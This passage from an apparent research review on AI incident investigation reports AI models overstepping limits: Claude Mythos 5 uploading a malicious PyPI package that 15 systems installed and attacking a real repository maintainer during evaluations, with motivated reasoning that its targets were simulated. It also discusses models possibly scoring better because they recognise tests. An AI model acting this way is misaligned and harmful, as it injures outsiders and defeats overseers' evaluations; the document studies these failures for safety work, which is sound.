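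The replies in the training pairs came from 20 language models, and some contributed far more than their share of the highest-ranked pairs. Removing everything from the four most over-represented models cut harmful replies to 2.33%, or to 1.17% with a variant of the ranking.

Xiao and Aranguri also clustered random test prompts with random training pairs to look for changes that nobody had thought to test. One cluster contained both training pairs that rewarded compliance and harmful prompts that the later checkpoint had started to answer. But *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's web version of the paper, explicitly does not claim that clustering alone would find the formatting trigger again. This limitation matters less to an incident investigator, who usually knows the harmful behaviour from the start.

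Ranking all the pairs took about 12 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30. Testing the ranking requires retraining the model, and for most models only the developer has the data to do that. Xiao and Aranguri tested one model family and one harmful behaviour, and they haven't tried the method on reinforcement learning.

### What published incident investigations have done

Two recent investigations examined actions that Claude models took against real systems. In both, researchers read the models' actions and written reasoning, and reran models on edited evidence to see what they would do next.

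In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents from cybersecurity exercises that a configuration error had connected to the internet. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from chosen points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

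The same experiment gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had stopped its own attack when it realised that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

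Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool output without the preceding context were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic now attributes the attack to biased reasoning and recklessness.

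The UK AI Security Institute investigated a separate incident in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of a real software repository during one of the institute's evaluations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model received partway through the task. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator supplied all the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.

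After about four edits giving facts about the victim, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every observed sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed DO NOT ATTACK stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as motivated reasoning. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants meant the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. This behaviour is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. The model could reach the right conclusion when asked, but may not have reached it while attacking, and its errors consistently favoured finishing the task.

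Neither investigation identified what in training caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect training that favours task completion, but call their evidence indirect because they lack information about the training process. Anthropic had that information and still could not identify a single root cause. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise during training. Adding more alignment training environments reduced the rate on a separate test, which is evidence that the remedy helps but does not show what caused the problem.

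Evidence from activations has contributed less. In the PyPI case, Anthropic's interpretability analyses weakly suggested that some of what Mythos 5 wrote was inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in the Mythos 5 system card, where it says its analyses indicate that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Karvonen and colleagues' warning applies to this claim, because the model's awareness of a transgression may not influence what it does.

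Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports something closer to a causal test. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic steered the model by adding to its activations directions associated with emotions or character traits. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, while those for frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect. This shows that such states can affect how recklessly the model acts. But steering adds a general direction instead of copying a matched state from another run, so it doesn't show what a particular prompt or training change contributed.

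A search of recent system cards and incident reports found no published investigation that patched activations across both prompts and checkpoints. Järviniemi and colleagues came closest in design by testing the edited summaries on several models. But they compared the models' behaviour and reasoning, not their activations, and the models were different releases rather than checkpoints known to come from one training line.

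The PyPI incident would be a reasonable place to try the full design. Most of Anthropic's edits barely changed the actions, so they leave almost no prompt effect for patching to explain. The unambiguous evidence did stop the attack, so a transcript with that evidence could serve as the benign comparison prompt. Anthropic could then run both transcripts on an earlier checkpoint of Mythos 5.

### Whether a repair holds on new prompts

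A repair can work on the incident prompt and fail on others. But Goodfire reports that removing training pairs from OLMo 2 also reduced harmful replies to prompts with additional formatting instructions and with other types of added instruction.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models considered that they might be in an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so their lower rates of attempted delivery may reflect either better behaviour or better recognition of the test.

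In Anthropic's own simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These two models therefore look only partly repaired in this simulation, although they look almost fully repaired in the other set of scenarios. In this simulation, they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so even the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems.

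A low rate can also depend on obstacles in the test. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 exercises, but its reasoning was mostly about practical barriers, such as the difficulty of setting up an attack, and less often about scope or harm. It could try more often where an attack is easier.
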